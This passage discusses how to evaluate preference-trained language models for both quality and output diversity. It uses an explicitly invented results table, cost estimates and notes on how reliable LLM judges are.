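The numbers below are invented and describe two preference methods trained from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs. Their strengths are chosen so that both have a measured KL of 10. The test uses 500 story prompts, 16 answers per prompt, no top-p cut-off and three training runs per method. The 95% margins are ±2 points for win rate, ±0.01 for expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), ±0.02 for Sentence-BERT diversity and ±0.3 for the count of good answers.

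| Model | Temperature | Win rate | EAD | Sentence-BERT diversity | Distinct good answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.0 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 5.1 |
| Method A | 0.7 | 63% | 0.66 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| Method A | 1.0 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 4.7 |
| Method A | 1.3 | 52% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 5.2 |
| Method B | 1.0 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 5.6 |
| Method B | 1.3 | 43% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 4.3 |

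At a temperature of 1.0, neither method dominates the other. But A at 1.0 and B at 0.7 have the same win rate, and with these settings B gives 0.5 more distinct good answers. That is slightly more than the margin for a difference between two such counts (about 0.4). B's lead of 0.02 in Sentence-BERT diversity is within the margin, and A's wording is more varied.

Raising A's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increases both general diversity scores but lowers the number of distinct good answers, so the added variety comes from answers that failed the filter. A table with only the rows for 1.0 would show neither this nor B's advantage at equal quality. A full report would add answer length, across-input diversity and the share of answers that passed the filter, and would repeat the table for factual questions and other types of task.

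### The cost of doing this

Training is likely to be the largest expense. Comparing five preference methods at four strengths each takes 20 training runs, and two more runs of each method at one strength bring the total to 30. With sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts at each of five temperatures, each model writes 40,000 answers, or 1.2 million across the 30 models. The win rate needs only one answer per prompt at each temperature, or 75,000 judgments in total. Filtering for quality requires a judgment of every answer, so researchers could filter answers to fewer prompts or use tasks with an automatic check.

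A small research group could still improve on present practice with little extra work by testing its existing models at two temperatures and calculating across-input diversity from answers it already has.

Collecting more judgments doesn't make up for an unreliable judge. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from DPO and PPO using two different prompts. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked about conciseness. Human raters chose DPO 58% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with them about the winner only when the prompt mentioned conciseness.

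Judges may also become less consistent at high temperatures, which matter most for diversity. In Janiak and colleagues' checks on the LLaMA SFT model, two judges agreed on factuality 70.6% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 63.2% at 1.0. If verdicts are noisier at high temperatures, the high-temperature ends of the quality–diversity curves and the decisions about which answers count as good are noisier too. Researchers could have people check a sample of verdicts at each temperature instead of validating the judge once.

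Once every paper reports a diversity score, researchers will have a reason to raise it. They could do this even without training on the metric, by choosing the temperature, checkpoint or embedding model that gives their method the best score. Fixing these choices before seeing the results would help. Publishing the sampled answers would also help, because others could then test them with a metric that nobody had used to select the model.
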